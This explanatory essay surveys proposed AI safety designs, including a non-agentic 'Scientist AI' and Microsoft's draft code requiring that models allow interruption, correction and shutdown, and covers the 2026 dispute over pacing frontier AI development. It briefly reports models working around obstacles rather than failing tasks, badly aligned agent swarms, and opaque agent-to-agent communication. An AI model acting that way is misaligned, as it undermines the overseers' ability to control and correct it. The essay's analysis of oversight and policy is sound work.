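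If this design worked, it would restore the assumption that a device does not act against its safeguards, because the device would have no goals that a safeguard could obstruct. It would need a training method that reliably produces honest probabilities and a way to confirm that the system had not acquired goals, which researchers cannot yet do by reading the parameters. Its estimates would also have to remain reliable against an agent that might be looking for harms they miss. Even then, someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer, so its safety depends partly on who has access to it.

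Microsoft's approach is closer to current practice. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models, with human control as the first priority. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code overrides the instructions of the business that runs a model, and those override the user's. Neither the business nor the user can override the rule that a model must let people interrupt, correct or shut it down. A model must fail a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and Microsoft accepts a narrower system in exchange for control, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

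The rule about failing tasks addresses a real problem, since many of the incidents of 2026 began when a model worked around an obstacle instead of giving up. The code also forbids models from reasoning or communicating with other agents in ways that people cannot readily understand. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes planned tests for 15 basic behaviours. In one, a model has to stop a file transfer when told to, without undoing completed steps on its own initiative.

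These are requirements, like the kettle engineer's demand for a switch that works when the water boils, and Microsoft has no sure way to turn them into parameters. It had not yet trained any model on the draft, and intends to use a revised version from 2027. It concedes that the 15 behaviours may conflict. Its sample tests are synthetic conversations, whereas the worst incidents of 2026 happened during long tasks with software tools. Microsoft asked for public comments on most of the difficult questions: how to instil the right values more firmly, which wording is too loose to evaluate, and what happens when several agents work together (request quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

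All of these designs sacrifice some usefulness. A system with a safety proof can work only where its world model applies, a Scientist AI leaves action to others, and a model that fails tasks disappoints customers. A company that accepts these losses alone may lose business to one that doesn't, which is a large part of why developers themselves began asking governments to set the pace of development.

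### The dispute over pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued for doing this early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down will be unable to coordinate, or will have to do it by much worse means. By the priority test, this is one of the easier requests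 to justify, since preparing to slow down requires far less sacrifice than slowing down.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, giving two reasons for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone well enough to be worth studying. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument about the share of harm averted is plausible, though it depends on developers spending the extra time on safety.

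Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the five parts of the legislation Amodei proposed in November. Companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

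The 60-day waiting period would give people more time to understand one system before they build the next, but Anthropic took longer than that to notice the false murder tip.

At about the same time, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen quote the pair's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

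David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

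These are good reasons for the government, rather than the companies, to choose and pay the evaluators. They don't show that evaluation is useless, and METR did publicly criticise Anthropic for understating its acceleration. Lawmakers can also limit the burden on small firms. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill, the Frontier Act, that would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources. President Trump dismissed the September proposals for nearly the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that could bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax.

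Sacks gave Amodei a simpler reply in September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic think their models are too dangerous, they can slow down without anyone's permission, and the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can do this to some extent. But it may not be enough because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, each company gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Sacks also suggested that the two companies could agree not to build superintelligence, and told them to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law. But antitrust law exists to examine agreements like this one, in which two dominant companies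 would hold back a product.

Sacks also thinks China is very unlikely to join an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. According to the paper, the domestic rules would probably slow China somewhat too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

Other critics want much more. Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

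A different objection comes from history. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people have debated restrictions on one new technology after another, and warn against imposing them by default. In the 1990s, for example, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies built deliberately weak versions into software for foreign customers. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many web browsers into using the weak keys.

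Other early warnings were correct. The physician Alice Hamilton warned of the dangers of leaded petrol in 1925. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and judged that only four had led to unnecessary regulation. Their cases came from fields unlike computing, so neither their figure nor a selection of famous panics can be applied to AI.

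Lawmakers can limit the harm from a false alarm by choosing measures that are easy to reverse. A company can send its embedded evaluators home and a 60-day waiting period can lapse, but a permanent licensing agency would be much harder to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that emergency powers over AI would become permanent, and an expiry date in the law would partly address that worry.
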